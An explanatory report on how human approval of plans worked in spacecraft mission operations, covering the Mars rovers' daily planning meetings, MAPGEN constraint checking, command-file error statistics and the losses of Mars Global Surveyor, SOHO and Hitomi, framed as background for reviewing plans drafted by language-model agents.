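# Conditions that made human plan approval workable in mission operations

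## What did it mean to approve a plan in mission operations?

Plan approval is a procedure in which people examine a plan, meaning a proposed set of actions with their order or timing, and accept or refuse it before anyone carries out the first action. Spacecraft controllers and military staffs have worked this way for decades, often with software drafting part of the plan and sometimes all of it. Developers of language-model agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, have since adopted the same procedure, with the agent drafting a plan and waiting for its user to agree. Whether one user can do what a room of mission controllers did depends on what made the controllers' review succeed.

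NASA's Mars Exploration Rover mission left unusually good records of such days. Its two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, landed on opposite sides of Mars in January 2004 to look for signs of past water. Each had six wheels, cameras on a mast, and an arm for pressing instruments against rock and soil. The rovers ran on solar power, and their designers planned for them to work for 90 sols, or Martian days, which are about 40 minutes longer than Earth days. A team based at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California ended up operating both rovers for years.

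The team could not steer the Mars Exploration Rovers with anything like a joystick, because a signal takes between 6 and 44 minutes to reach Mars and return (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations*, 2009). In the early mission, each rover instead worked through a list of instructions by day, sent its results to Earth in the late afternoon and went into sleep mode. The team wrote the next list during the Martian night. They could not write it weeks ahead, because nobody knew how a drive had ended or what ground lay around the rover until the data came in (NASA Tech Briefs, *Mission Operations of the Mars Exploration Rovers*, 2007).

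### Agreeing on the goals

The planning day began when the data arrived. Bass, Wales and Shah (2004), in *Choosing Mars-Time*, put the operating staff at about 250 people. One ten-hour shift studied the data and made recommendations, and two more turned them into commands. On the first shift, engineers worked out the vehicle's state and instrument specialists did the same for the instruments. They then briefed the incoming shift face to face.

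Meanwhile the scientists, in groups for geology, atmosphere and so on, listed what they wanted the rover to do next. The mission wanted them to ask for more than the rover could do, and they did. Bresina, Jonsson and colleagues explain in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* that the scientists had only rough guidance at this stage on how much power and time would be available on the next sol, and a short list of requests might have left some of it unused. Somebody would therefore have to cut requests later in the day.

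The requests went to the Science Operations Working Group meeting, which was the first approval gate. An approval gate is a point that work cannot pass until named people have accepted it. *Best Practices in Shift Handover Communication* (Parke and Mishkin, 2005) charts a typical day from Spirit's first 85 sols, when the meeting lasted two hours and about 66 people attended. Scientists and engineers argued over rival proposals for the next sol and settled on one. They had the latest data, the engineers' report on the vehicle's health, and a long-term planner's advice on the direction the mission should take.

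Refusal at this gate mostly meant that one group's observation lost to another's. Rover planners, the engineers who write the commands for driving and for moving the arm, also had a say, since they could tell the scientists that a target was awkward to reach. In *My first day roving on Mars*, a trainee on the Opportunity team describes watching the scientists in August 2013 debate two rocks, consult the rover planners and pick the rock that was easier to approach. NASA JPL's *Science Operations*, which sets out procedures for the later rover Curiosity, whose team had a similar structure, is more explicit about authority. Under these procedures, the chair leads the scientists to a consensus and decides if they cannot reach one, and another member records why one observation was chosen over another.

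These people were responsible for choosing the science. They had not yet established that the battery could support it, and they sometimes knowingly exceeded recommended limits. Each sol, Opportunity's long-term planner recommended a limit on how much new data to collect. In *A Week In the Life, bSols 2694-2696* (2011), a team member admitted that over one run of sols they tended to collect more than double that amount, knowing it would cause a backlog in the rover's memory some days later. That limit was soft, and the next person's job was to check the plan against the hard ones.

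### The timed plan and the person who defended it

That person was the Tactical Activity Planner, the operator who built the daily plan and defended it at the approval meeting. The planner merged the agreed observations with what the engineers needed, such as a test of how a heater warmed one of the rover's motors, to produce a schedule of activities. An activity is one unit of a spacecraft plan, such as a drive, a picture or a heater warm-up, and each had a start and an end in the timed plan. Bresina and colleagues give "Camera heater on at 8:00 for 25 minutes" as an example of an entry.

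The schedule had to follow the flight rules, a written set of rules, agreed in advance, for how operators may use the spacecraft. One forbade moving the arm while the rover was driving. The scientists added their own conditions for the day, such as at least 30 minutes between measurements of how clear the air was. Breaking one of these conditions would spoil an observation without endangering the vehicle. The schedule also had to stay within the limits of battery charge, onboard memory and the capacity to send data home.

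The planner did this work in a program called MAPGEN. It placed requested activities on a timeline that followed the flight rules and stayed within the rover's resources, and it added supporting activities, such as heating, where a request depended on them. MAPGEN could build the whole plan automatically, but planners usually added a few requests at a time so they could understand the plan they would later have to explain. Bresina and colleagues note that before MAPGEN, operators traditionally made spacecraft plans by hand and used software mainly to simulate them and flag flight rule violations.

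In the trainee's account from 2013, the sol was supposed to be easy, with a drive of a couple of metres and some pictures looking back at the tracks. But two long observations had left the battery at 80 percent, and the planners found that even this short drive would drain it dangerously low. They scheduled a morning nap in the sun for the rover, which helped but not enough. After several more rounds of changes, they cleared the required level by 0.1 ampere-hours. All of this came after the scientists had signed off on the goals, so approving a goal did not commit anyone to a plan that could meet it.

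When the plan was complete, the Tactical Activity Planner took it to the activity plan approval meeting, which Bresina and colleagues call the critical gate for activity plans. The planner presented the plan to scientists and mission specialists, who criticised it and, if all went well, accepted it, perhaps with small changes. The planner had to understand the plan, defend it and sign off on its validity, including the parts the software had placed.

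By 2009, according to Barrett and colleagues, the people in that meeting could look at the master schedule, software reports on whether the schedule was valid, and a visual rendering of how the rover and its arm would move. The specialists and the scientists were looking for different faults. The specialists were responsible for the vehicle. The scientists had asked for too much and the planner had cut some of their requests, so they needed to see whether what was left still served the purpose they had argued for. On Curiosity, the procedures gave this duty to the chair of the science meeting, who followed the plan through the rest of the day to protect the scientists' wishes.

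The same 2013 shift shows how a specialist's objection worked in practice. To reach the chosen rock, Opportunity would have had to straddle a smaller one, and its arm hangs down slightly when stowed. The rover planners put their three-dimensional simulation on the screen and rotated it so that everyone could study the obstacle. A scientist on the line asked whether they could simply raise the arm. "Too risky," said the Tactical Uplink Lead, the engineer in charge of preparing that day's commands. This ended the discussion, and the team decided to drive up to the small rock, stop, and take better pictures. The trainee had whispered the same question a few minutes earlier and been told that it was too risky because the arm bobs about on rough ground.

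This exchange took place while the team was still building the plan, before any formal vote on it, which seems to have been common. The team had already discussed and dropped much of what the approval meeting might have refused, so a well-prepared meeting could be short. In August 2011, on a day of difficult arm movements, the organisers asked the rover planners when they would be ready for the approval meeting. The planners said one o'clock, later than usual, and the meeting took 15 minutes. The planner who kept the diary credited the extra preparation, and contrasted that day with others when the meeting ran late because a script had broken. This is one person's impression of a handful of shifts, but it suggests that the length of the meeting is a poor measure of how much review took place.

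### From the approved plan to the command file

A rover runs commands and cannot run a timed plan, so the team wrote commands from the approved plan. Operators send these low-level instructions to the spacecraft in a command file, which contains a good deal that the plan does not.

A drive is the clearest example. It may appear on the schedule as a single block with a start and an end. In the commands, the rover planners broke it into small steps, with checks on progress and safety between them and branches for failed checks, because nobody could know what lay under the dust or which way the wheels would slip. A reviewer could be right to approve "drive to the rock, 40 minutes" and the commands could still contain a wrong distance, or a limit so tight that the drive stopped at once. The schedule also left out some housekeeping. Barrett and colleagues describe operators adding notes to it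 by hand, in a spreadsheet, so that scripts could insert commands that MAPGEN did not track.

The institutions that built the instruments often supplied their commands. The team kept an archive of every observation sequence that had run on Mars, and often wrote a new one by adjusting an old one. Someone still had to choose the right version, which depended on the time of day, the light and the angle to the target. On Curiosity, JPL assigned each instrument a specialist who created, validated and delivered its commands. JPL also made the chair of the science meeting responsible for verifying that all the specialists had done their validation.

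So the commands needed their own checks, and in the practice of 2009 there were two. The team first met to inspect the separate pieces and approve them for assembly. Scripts then joined the pieces, and a simulation of the whole file checked for timing errors and broken flight rules. If it found a violation, which was rare, the team either edited the file and simulated it again or waived the rule. Barrett and colleagues describe a waiver as a formal act, allowed only under limited conditions. Analysis might show that the rule did not apply in the circumstances, or the forbidden action might be the way to reduce the danger to a spacecraft already in trouble. Reviewers could therefore stop a plan that the software had passed or let through one that it had flagged.

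The last inspection was of the assembled file, before transmission. In 2013 the team did this in a walk-through, with people around the room calling out "check!" as each confirmed that the file represented their part correctly. Each person vouched only that the commands would do what the team had agreed to do, and was no longer judging whether the rock was worth visiting or whether ten o'clock was a good time to leave.

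During the first months, a third shift took over late in the process, and the handover added another safeguard to this final stage. Parke and Mishkin describe the outgoing and incoming teams spending an hour going through the validated plan together. They considered the handover both a benefit and a risk, because the newcomers brought fresh eyes but had missed the arguments that produced the plan, and errors in many industries cluster just after a change of shift. The tactical leads, who overlapped with one another around the clock and took part in all the major meetings, maintained context between shifts. The file was transmitted only after a further approval, which the team called radiation approval.

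### When is an approval gate workable?

In this report, an approval gate is workable if reviewers catch most of the harmful plans that reach them, the mission can spare the time and staff for review, and rejected plans do not go ahead. All three conditions must hold at once, since a team could catch every harmful plan by approving none, or use very little time and staff by approving everything.

An unsuccessful plan was not necessarily harmful. In August 2011, one of Opportunity's drives stopped early because the ground in view had too few features for the rover to measure its own progress. In an earlier entry of the diary that contains *A Week In the Life, bSols 2694-2696*, the planner judged that botched drives of this sort had lost the team a sol or two and that the rover had never been in danger. Approving such a plan led to a disappointing drive, but approving one that would drain the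 battery or catch the arm on a rock could harm the rover.

Besides taking up hours and salaries, the daily process strained the team. Members lived on Martian time, starting work about 40 minutes later each day. Bass and colleagues report that one tired member walked into a wall and another reported falling asleep at a freeway on-ramp, though they add that such things happen wherever people work long night shifts. The mission could sustain this schedule for about three months, and by the start of its extended phase it had cut the daily process from 19 hours to an average of eight. Excess caution could also waste time on Mars. Bass and colleagues describe a solar-powered lander as a dying asset, so a needless refusal could waste a sol that the scientists might not get back.

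The rover team met the last part of the test so completely that it is easy to overlook. Transmission was a separate step, taken on Earth after the final approval. Until then, the rover could not act on the plan, and an objection at any gate could still stop the plan. A review fails the test, however skilled the reviewers, if it starts after the first actions have run or if the work continues while objections are filed.

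Four features of mission operations may have made plan review workable. The first is a closed domain, one in which people have already listed and modelled the possible actions, their effects and the states that matter. The second is written flight rules, which gave reviewers and software a standard set in advance. The third is a slow cadence, where cadence means how often a new plan needs approval and how long reviewers have for each. A rover needed a new plan at most once a sol. The fourth is expert reviewers, who knew the vehicle, the instruments or the science well enough to object to a plan that had passed every automatic check.

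## How often did harmful commands get past the reviewers?

Nobody can give a catch rate for these reviews, because missions recorded the mistakes that got through but seldom counted the ones that reviewers stopped. If a team sent three faulty command files in a year, its reviewers might have stopped another 97, or only three. The catch rate would be 97 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second, but the record of errors in flight would be the same. No mission ran without review for a few years to provide a comparison. The records can still show roughly when errors tended to get past review, and investigators have traced a few of the worst to the checks that should have stopped them.

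### What JPL counted as an error

JPL counts command file errors. According to Meshkat and Bryant's *Managing the Risk of Command File Errors* (2013), the laboratory defines these as mistakes in files sent to the spacecraft, mistakes in the process of developing and delivering files, and failures to send files that should have been sent. Errors are counted regardless of consequences, so a wrong command that did nothing counts the same as one that ended a mission.

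This definition doesn't quite match how many harmful plans got past review. It includes omissions, which nobody could have caught by inspecting a file, and harmless slips. It probably excludes poor plans that the team turned into correct commands. For example, the count might have left out Opportunity's failed drive of August 2011, because the rover did what the team had told it to do.

In the JPL study *Analyzing human errors in flight mission operations*, Bruno, Welz and colleagues (1992) reviewed 1,580 incident reports from 1977 to 1991. The reports came from Voyager, which sent two probes to the outer planets, and Magellan, which mapped Venus by radar. The analysts classed 38 percent of the errors as human, which would be about 600 of the reports. They then grouped the 204 human-error reports from Magellan to look for common causes, and planned to add Voyager's later.

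The 38 percent is human error's share of the reported trouble, not a failure rate for commands. The study's summary doesn't include the number of commands the two missions sent. If Magellan's hardware had broken down less often, the human share would have gone up without anyone making more mistakes. Human error in operations also covers many mistakes that no command reviewer would see, such as those made by someone running a ground antenna.

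Many such incidents were small. Late on a Friday in November 1990, Magellan's controllers sent an update to match the radar mapping to the latest tracking data. The mission lost the data from four mapping orbits because of a problem in preparing or transmitting the commands, according to JPL's *Magellan Returns to Mapping of Venus* (1990). The spacecraft had resumed routine operations by Monday.

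### More errors in unfamiliar months

In later work at JPL, Meshkat's *The Art & Science of Managing Command File Errors* compared the number of errors in each month of a mission with the number of files sent that month, the number of commands in them, the amount of work the flight team produced, and a rating of how novel, or unfamiliar, the operations were. Examples of novelty in NASA's *Europa Clipper Uses New Software Assurance Process* are the first few months of a mission and unusual operations such as hitting a comet.

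Errors correlated most strongly with the number of files (0.57) and with novelty (0.53), on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They correlated more weakly with the number of individual commands (0.31) and the flight team's activity level (0.22).

The link with files is mostly to be expected, because every extra file is another chance to make a mistake. It doesn't show that reviewers did worse on each file when there were more of them. Novelty could affect the risk of each file, but novel months also tended to have many files, with a correlation of 0.58 between the two. We can calculate from Meshkat's table how strong each link is when the other variable is held fixed. The correlations are then about 0.38 for files and 0.30 for novelty, so both links remain in her data but are modest.

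Novelty and the number of files together accounted for about 40 percent of the month-to-month variation in errors, while all the variables combined accounted for about 50 percent. Meshkat warns that this calculation treats the error count, a small whole number, as a continuous quantity, but she still concludes that the two factors were very significant.

The weak link with activity suggests that unfamiliar work was more of a danger than a busy month, although the number of products a team made is a crude measure of how rushed its reviewers were. One plausible reason is that reviewers recognise mistakes partly by comparing new work with earlier work. The rover team could use its archive of past observations for this, but there is nothing to compare a first attempt with.

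### A model of the error rate

Meshkat built these findings into a spreadsheet called the Sigma Tool, which managers can use to judge whether their error count is unusual. The tool uses a binomial model, which treats each file as a separate trial with the same small probability p of producing an error. If a team sends n files, the expected number of errors is np. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually strays from np, is the square root of np(1 − p). Managers mark each month as high or low in novelty, and a high-novelty month raises p by 50 percent.

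In an invented example, a team sends 200 files in a routine month, each with a 1 percent chance of an error. The team should expect two errors, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. In a novel month the chance rises to 1.5 percent, so it should expect three errors, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. Five errors would be within the normal range in the novel month, but in the routine month they would be more than two standard deviations above the expected number, and a manager would have reason to look for a cause.

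A month without errors proves little. By the same arithmetic, a team would have no errors in about 13 percent of routine months and 5 percent of novel ones by luck alone. Meshkat made a similar point about a sample project that had gone for some time without an error. She wrote that the team's skill might not be the whole explanation, "because we are commanding so little and so repetitively". In novel operations, the same team should expect about one error every two months.

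The 50 percent increase is a setting in the tool, and Meshkat does not present it as a measured difference between novel and routine months. The model also assumes that errors are independent. That is doubtful when teams reuse procedures, because one faulty procedure can spoil every file that calls it. She describes a statistical test of whether the binomial model fits real command files but reports no result.

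She also built a more elaborate model, a Bayesian network, which calculates the chance of an error from the probabilities of possible causes such as training, workload and the quality of simulations. For one project it put the probability of a command error at 1.65 percent on average, 1.84 percent in early phases or critical events, and 0.78 percent in cruise, the long quiet period between them. She gives no observed error rate per file to compare with these model estimates. The early or critical figure is about 2.4 times the cruise figure, a much larger increase than the Sigma Tool's 50 percent. The two models compare different things, so they needn't agree, but the gap is a good reason not to quote either ratio as a fact about spaceflight.

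If the true rate of command file errors was around 1 percent of files, the rate of harmful errors must have been lower, because the definition also includes harmless errors. Meshkat doesn't estimate how much lower.

### What happened when JPL changed the process

The closest thing to an experiment was a change in JPL's procedures. After a run of commanding problems on four missions (Mars Global Surveyor, Stardust, Mars Odyssey and Genesis), the laboratory reviewed its whole process for preparing and sending commands. It adopted nine recommendations, and the rate of command errors fell on later missions, according to NASA's *Uplink Command Errors (A Cornerstone Lesson), 2002* (2005). The two NASA considered most important were to give every command a unique, clear identifier and to schedule regular training for flight teams.

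The later missions had different spacecraft and different staff, so the new procedures may not fully explain the improvement. Both of the main recommendations made it easier for the people already involved to notice that a command was wrong, and neither added another approval.

JPL had also tried giving reviewers more independence. Its command assurance staff began on a spacecraft team and later became a separate group that reported directly to project management. *Mission operations and command assurance* describes the benefits to flight projects as significant, though JPL was judging its own programme.

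### The loss of Mars Global Surveyor

NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor in 2006 after a faulty command. It was one of the four missions that had prompted JPL's review of commanding. The orbiter, operated by a Lockheed Martin team in Denver, had launched in 1996 and worked for ten years, longer than any earlier spacecraft at Mars. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), an internal review board's preliminary report, traces the loss to a discrepancy that had no practical importance.

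The spacecraft had two redundant control systems that were meant to hold identical settings. One setting specified where the main antenna should point if the spacecraft got into trouble. In September 2005, the operators updated it on the two systems at different times and entered the number with slightly different precision. The difference was too small to affect anything, but the team noticed it when they later read out the whole memory, and they decided to correct it.

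The team sent the correction in June 2006, using a command that wrote data directly to the computer's memory. They had specified the wrong addresses, so the new data corrupted both the limit on how far the solar arrays could turn and the emergency direction of the antenna, the setting they were trying to correct. The operators saw no sign of the damage for the next five months.

On 2 November, they sent routine commands to turn the solar arrays away from the Sun to control the temperature. Because the limits were gone, one array drove against its mechanical stop. The onboard fault protection registered a stuck drive and put the spacecraft into a contingency mode, in an orientation that exposed one of its two batteries to direct sunlight. That battery overheated. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and cut the charging short on every orbit. The other battery kept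 charging but could not carry the full load alone, and both were probably flat within 12 hours.

The controllers' only chance to see that something was wrong came during a scheduled 13-minute contact. They received many alarms, but the data also showed the array moving freely on its backup hardware and no sign of immediate danger. They called in the right engineers straight away. At the next contact, about two hours later, they received no normal signal. The corrupted antenna setting had pointed the antenna away from Earth, so the team could not see that the battery was overheating and the power supply was failing. NASA ended its formal recovery efforts on 28 January 2007.

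The board found that the team had followed its procedures and that these were inadequate to catch the errors. This is more worrying than carelessness, because the team could have completed every required step and still sent the command to the wrong address. The board does not say who looked at the addresses in June, or what they compared them with. A reviewer may have read them and missed the mistake, or the procedures may not have required anyone to check them.

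In 2007, JPL announced that the board had recommended, among other things, a more thorough review of all non-routine changes to stored data before anyone sends them. But NASA's 2007 lessons-learned entry describes the fatal command as a routine memory load. The extra review would happen only if someone recognised a change as non-routine, and a correction to a trivial mismatch is the sort of change people would approve with little scrutiny.

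The board also criticised the spacecraft's design, because its protective response had turned a battery towards the Sun. NASA had cut budgets and staff as it extended the mission, as is usual for long-lived spacecraft. The board found no direct evidence that these cuts caused the loss, but thought they can increase risk. It said the project should have reviewed the control settings periodically and assessed the risk from staff turnover.

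The same mission had an earlier, much less serious failure of review. In 1997, the team installed a new version of its ground software a day early without properly considering the effects of the change in date. The new version was incompatible with the software on the spacecraft, and the spacecraft repeated an engine burn it had already made. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Aerobraking Extra Burn Anomaly (1997)* (1998) concluded that the teams preparing commands must hear about such changes.

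### Where other reviews failed

A schedule change also contributed to the loss of contact with SOHO, a solar observatory run by NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), in June 1998. A joint investigation board found nothing wrong with the spacecraft itself but identified a series of errors on the ground (NASA/ESA, 1998).

The trouble began in February 1997, when SOHO's operations team changed a stored procedure without outside review. The change allowed the procedure to switch off one of the spacecraft's gyroscopes, which measure its rotation, to reduce wear. SOHO needed that gyroscope in safe mode, the protective state it entered automatically after a fault, so any procedure that stopped the gyroscope also had to enable the software that would restart it. The person who made the change did not know the system well enough and left out this step. An engineer from the spacecraft's manufacturer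 had explained the requirement by email while discussing related procedures, but the team never sent him this change.

The altered procedure came into operations in March 1997 with the mistake in it, but the team did not use it in a gyroscope calibration until 24 June 1998, according to NASA's *Million Mile Rescue* (2013). SOHO had gone into safe mode four times before that day without the omission causing any trouble.

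By then a scheduling problem with the ground antennas had led the team to run two operations back to back, using a new script. The script's reviewers looked at a list of procedure names. The altered procedure had kept its old name, so nothing on the list showed that it would now stop the gyroscope. The reviewers approved the script by mistake, and they had little chance of catching the error without reading the commands themselves.

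The team also began the operation without resolving a warning from NASA's simulator, which had indicated problems with the planned timeline. Staff were still trying to work out why its results differed from ESA's. By the test set out earlier, the approval gate was no longer working, because the plan went ahead with an objection still open.

That evening an error in another procedure sent SOHO into safe mode. During the recovery, the engineers saw that two gyroscopes disagreed. One had stopped, but they concluded that the working one was faulty. Standard procedure called for a formal review by senior managers and engineers before anyone declared a key component failed, but nobody convened one. The engineers switched off the working gyroscope and lost contact less than an hour later. Engineers eventually recovered SOHO, but not Mars Global Surveyor.

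Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray satellite, broke up in orbit in March 2016. It was spinning too fast, and a bad setting caused the thruster firings meant to slow it down to speed it up instead. Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite* reported, citing the Japanese space agency, JAXA, that controllers had sent the setting on 28 February to allow for a six-metre structure the satellite had just extended, but the new values did not properly account for it.

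JAXA investigated and published its account in the *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016). The Register (2016), drawing on a summary by the website Spaceflight 101, reported that the project had no documented plan for changing the thruster settings once the structure was extended. JAXA had told an outside company to make the change, and the two did not share the technical details, so JAXA's staff would have found it hard to check the values even if asked. As with Mars Global Surveyor, design also contributed, because the designers had allowed one instrument for measuring the satellite's orientation to override all the others.

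The faults in these three spacecraft had been in place for nearly 16 months on SOHO, five months on Mars Global Surveyor and about four weeks on Hitomi before they were exposed. The operators of Mars Global Surveyor had a sensible reason to turn the solar arrays in November. They could have reviewed that plan carefully and still approved it, because the danger was in a setting that the plan depended on. Reviewing plans protects a spacecraft only if somebody also reviews changes to the stored settings and procedures that the plans use.

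Voyager 2's error took effect much sooner. On 21 July 2023, a series of planned commands accidentally turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth, and JPL did not restore full contact until early August. The commands were planned, so somebody had presumably approved them. In its short public notices, JPL described the result but not the review, so it is unclear whether a reviewer missed the mistake or the team skipped a check that would have found it.

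## What could be checked by machine before people looked?

Before the rover team met to approve a day's plan, software had already checked it for clashing activities, missing warm-ups and a battery running too low. Engineers had given the software a description of the rover and written down what the rover must never do. A closed domain and written flight rules depend on each other. "Keep the arm safe" is too vague for a program to test, so the rule has to be something like "no arm movement during a drive", and somebody has to define an arm movement and a drive and specify how long each one takes.

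### Reducing a rover to a list of activities

Nobody can list everything a rover might meet on Mars, but the engineers limited what a plan could contain. Operators could use only certain types of activity, and each type came with a description of what it needed and what it used up.

These descriptions went into APGEN, a JPL planning tool that had served several earlier missions and became the front end of MAPGEN. Bresina and colleagues describe three main parts: a database of activities, each at a specific time; a method for calculating the state of the spacecraft's resources; and a display where people could view and edit the plan. APGEN contained no knowledge of any particular spacecraft, so each mission supplied it in a set of files called an adaptation. These files defined the activity types, the states to track, how activities changed those states, and which combinations were not allowed.

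An activity type is like a form with blanks for details such as the start time. *MAPGEN Planner* (Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of taking a picture, for which the model requires the camera to be available throughout and to be on and warmed up beforehand. Once someone has entered these requirements in the model, no planner has to remember them.

APGEN worked out the consequences of a plan by simulating it forward from the spacecraft's expected state. It went through the activities in time order and updated the state as each one began and ended. The simulation tracked both on/off states, such as whether a heater was running, and quantities, such as battery charge. The program then compared these states with the list of illegal combinations and highlighted any it found.

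APGEN could find rule violations but could not repair them. Ai-Chang and colleagues describe the usual routine, in which the user asked for the resources and rule violations, changed the plan by hand to remove the violations, and asked again. APGEN also could not represent a relationship between two activities. If a scientist wanted two readings half an hour apart, the program stored only the two start times, not the requirement that they be half an hour apart.

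The results also depended on the inputs. *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) lists the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter among NASA mishaps. The software that calculated the spacecraft's path needed thruster data in metric units but received it in English units, which understated the thrusters' effect by a factor of 4.45. A closed domain makes the calculation possible, but someone still has to check that the inputs describe the spacecraft correctly.

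### Decisions made before the shift began

Hayden and Tumer's survey of three NASA centres also contains some of the Mars rovers' flight rules. The arm "shall be in a stowed position whenever rover wheels or steering motors are actuated". The battery had to stay at least 40 percent full for the first 30 days on the surface and at least 20 percent after that, with an allowance for uncertainty about dust. Operators could not use the science instruments while the rock abrasion tool was grinding, because the dust could contaminate them.

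The survey's fullest account of how rules came about is from Johnson Space Center, which ran flights of the Space Shuttle and the American side of the International Space Station. The programme office and its suppliers looked for hazards and described each one in a report. The operations staff then chose controls, which might be a step in a procedure, extra training for the crew, or a flight rule. For example, exhaust from the Shuttle's thrusters could break the station's solar panels during docking, so the staff wrote a rule that fixed the American panels at set angles before the Shuttle came within 400 feet. The limit for the Russian panels was 170 feet. Below the text of the rule, the staff recorded the engineering analysis behind it and the number of the hazard report.

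Another docking rule shows why it helped to settle such matters early. Once the Shuttle and station had caught hold of each other, the station had to stop controlling its orientation, or the forces might exceed the docking mechanism's limits. A station computer was supposed to make the change. If it had not done so 20 seconds after the Shuttle crew confirmed capture, the station's crew or the ground would send the command. If the Shuttle crew had no confirmation of the change after 65 seconds, they would open the latches. The rule also listed who could give that confirmation.

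Nobody could have worked out the strength of a docking mechanism in the 45 seconds between the two deadlines. The 20-second wait also addressed a concern at mission control in Moscow that commands from several sources might arrive at once and cause problems. The two control centres had settled their disagreement before any crew needed the answer. A related rule, on what to do if a laser rangefinder failed while the Shuttle was flying around the station, cites a joint panel's decision of 10 March 1998.

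Rover planners had hours, so they benefited mostly by avoiding the same argument every day. A scientist who wanted a longer drive could dispute the estimate of how much power it would use, but could not reopen the question of whether 38 percent was enough charge in the second week. Any exception required a waiver. For the commands that controlled a mission's most critical events, JPL had the manager of the operations team decide on waivers. Requiring a waiver put the burden of making the case on the person who wanted to take the risk, whereas an open discussion might have put it on whoever felt uneasy.

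Some rules covered situations that could be foreseen but not settled in advance, and left the decision to people. If the Shuttle lost one of the sensors it needed for docking and could not recover it, the rule allowed the crew to consider continuing. According to the note beneath the rule, they were to weigh possible damage to the station against the aims of the mission.

A limit set in advance can also be wrong. The NEAR spacecraft had a safety limit on sideways acceleration that was too low for its design. When it fired its engine to enter orbit around the asteroid Eros, the normal startup jolt exceeded the limit, and the onboard software aborted the burn as designed. The script for handling an aborted burn was missing a command, so the spacecraft tumbled and its thrusters fired thousands of times, wasting fuel.

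Other limits were right most of the time. The Earth-observing satellite EO-1 had an automatic monitor that reacted when the spacecraft turned towards the Sun with its instrument covers open, since sunlight would damage the instruments. The same turn was harmless in the Earth's shadow. Operators had to remember to switch the monitor off for turns in shadow and on again afterwards.

JPL kept the rovers' rules in a spreadsheet that was too long for Hayden and Tumer to reproduce. They don't say how many rules there were or what share of them software could check. Their examples suggest that the share was large, because nearly all of them concern the timing of activities, the positions of covers and instruments, temperatures or battery charge. One example clearly needed a person, because it required the arm to stay where it was after a drive "until the flight team has verified that it has adequate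 clearance". A program could flag any plan that moved the arm after a drive, but somebody had to look at where the rover had stopped to decide whether there was enough room.

### Keeping a plan legal while people edited it

Planners learned about problems sooner in MAPGEN than in APGEN. Suppose a picture must start between 10:10 and 10:30. In APGEN, the planner could put it at 11:00 and find out about the violation later. In MAPGEN, the picture would stop at 10:30 if the planner tried to drag it past that time. Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues call this active enforcement in their paper *MAPGEN*, written after the rovers had landed.

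Machine checking worked for two kinds of constraint. General constraints applied to every activity of a type, such as the requirement that the rover's computer be on during any drive. Daily constraints applied to a single activity, such as the requirement that the day's drive to a particular rock finish by 13:30. The planners entered the daily constraints in a separate program, the Constraint Editor.

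MAPGEN treated each start and end as an unknown time, and each requirement as a limit on the difference between two of these times. A set of such limits is called a simple temporal network. For example, two readings of how clear the air is might have to start at times R1 and R2, with the second at least 30 minutes after the first. The requirement is R2 − R1 ≥ 30, which is the same as R1 − R2 ≤ −30. The second form can be represented as an arrow of length −30 from R2 to R1.

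Suppose that the first reading cannot start before 10:00 and the second must start by 10:20. These requirements add an arrow of length 20 from 10:00 to R2, and an arrow of length 0 from R1 back to 10:00. The three arrows now form a loop:

10:00 → R2 → R1 → 10:00, with a total length of 20 − 30 + 0 = −10.

A loop with a negative total means the requirements cannot all hold. Here the window is ten minutes too short. MAPGEN could look for such loops with the Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network. The work grows fairly slowly with the size of the network, which matters if the program has to respond while someone is moving activities around.

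If the deadline for the second reading moves to 11:30, the loop has a total length of 60 and the requirements are consistent. The shortest paths also give the range of possible start times, which is 10:00 to 11:00 for the first reading and 10:30 to 11:30 for the second. Every time in each range belongs to at least one legal plan, but the planner cannot choose the two times independently. If the first reading starts at 11:00, the second must start at 11:30.

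The ban on moving the arm during a drive is harder to represent. Either the arm work must finish before the drive starts or the drive must finish before the arm work starts, and no single limit on the difference between two times can express that choice. MAPGEN chose one order and added it to the network as if it were a requirement. If that order led to a contradiction, the program could try the other one. Ten such choices can produce up to 1,024 combinations, so most of the difficulty was in finding a good set of orders.

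The plan can now include an hour of arm work and a 40-minute drive that must end by noon. Each reading takes five minutes. The rovers' rules also barred the wheels and the arm from moving while the main camera was collecting data. One possible plan is a reading at 10:00, the drive from 10:05 to 10:45, the second reading at 10:45, and the arm work from 10:50 to 11:50. All the times fit, but the arm would move after the drive, before anyone on Earth had checked its clearance.

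The arm work therefore has to come first, and only one arrangement then fits: a reading at 10:00, the arm work from 10:05 to 11:05, the second reading at 11:05, and the drive from 11:10 to 11:50. This leaves ten minutes to spare. If the planner moves the arm work five minutes later, MAPGEN also moves the second reading and the drive five minutes later. The planner can drag the start of the drive no later than 11:20.

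Bresina and colleagues also gave planners a "super-move", which swapped the order of two activities that could not overlap. MAPGEN temporarily dropped the order it had chosen for them, and when the planner released the activity being moved, it searched for a legal plan that put the activity as close as possible to where it was released. If there wasn't one, the plan stayed as it was. In all these operations, MAPGEN changed the plan as little as it could, so planners did not have to reinterpret it after every edit.

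### Checking the same plan's energy

The network covers only times, so the software also has to simulate the plan to see whether the battery can support it. The table below illustrates this with invented figures. The battery holds 500 watt-hours and starts half full, and the solar panels supply one watt-hour a minute.

| Time | Activity | Energy in (Wh) | Energy used (Wh) | Battery at end (Wh) | Charge |
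|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00–10:05 | First reading | 5 | 6 | 249 | 49.8% |
| 10:05–11:05 | Arm work | 60 | 90 | 219 | 43.8% |
| 11:05–11:10 | Second reading | 5 | 6 | 218 | 43.6% |
| 11:10–11:50 | Drive | 40 | 100 | 158 | 31.6% |

In the first 30 days, the rule required a charge of at least 40 percent, and this plan would break it at 11:22, 12 minutes into the drive. From day 30 the limit was 20 percent, and the same plan would pass easily.

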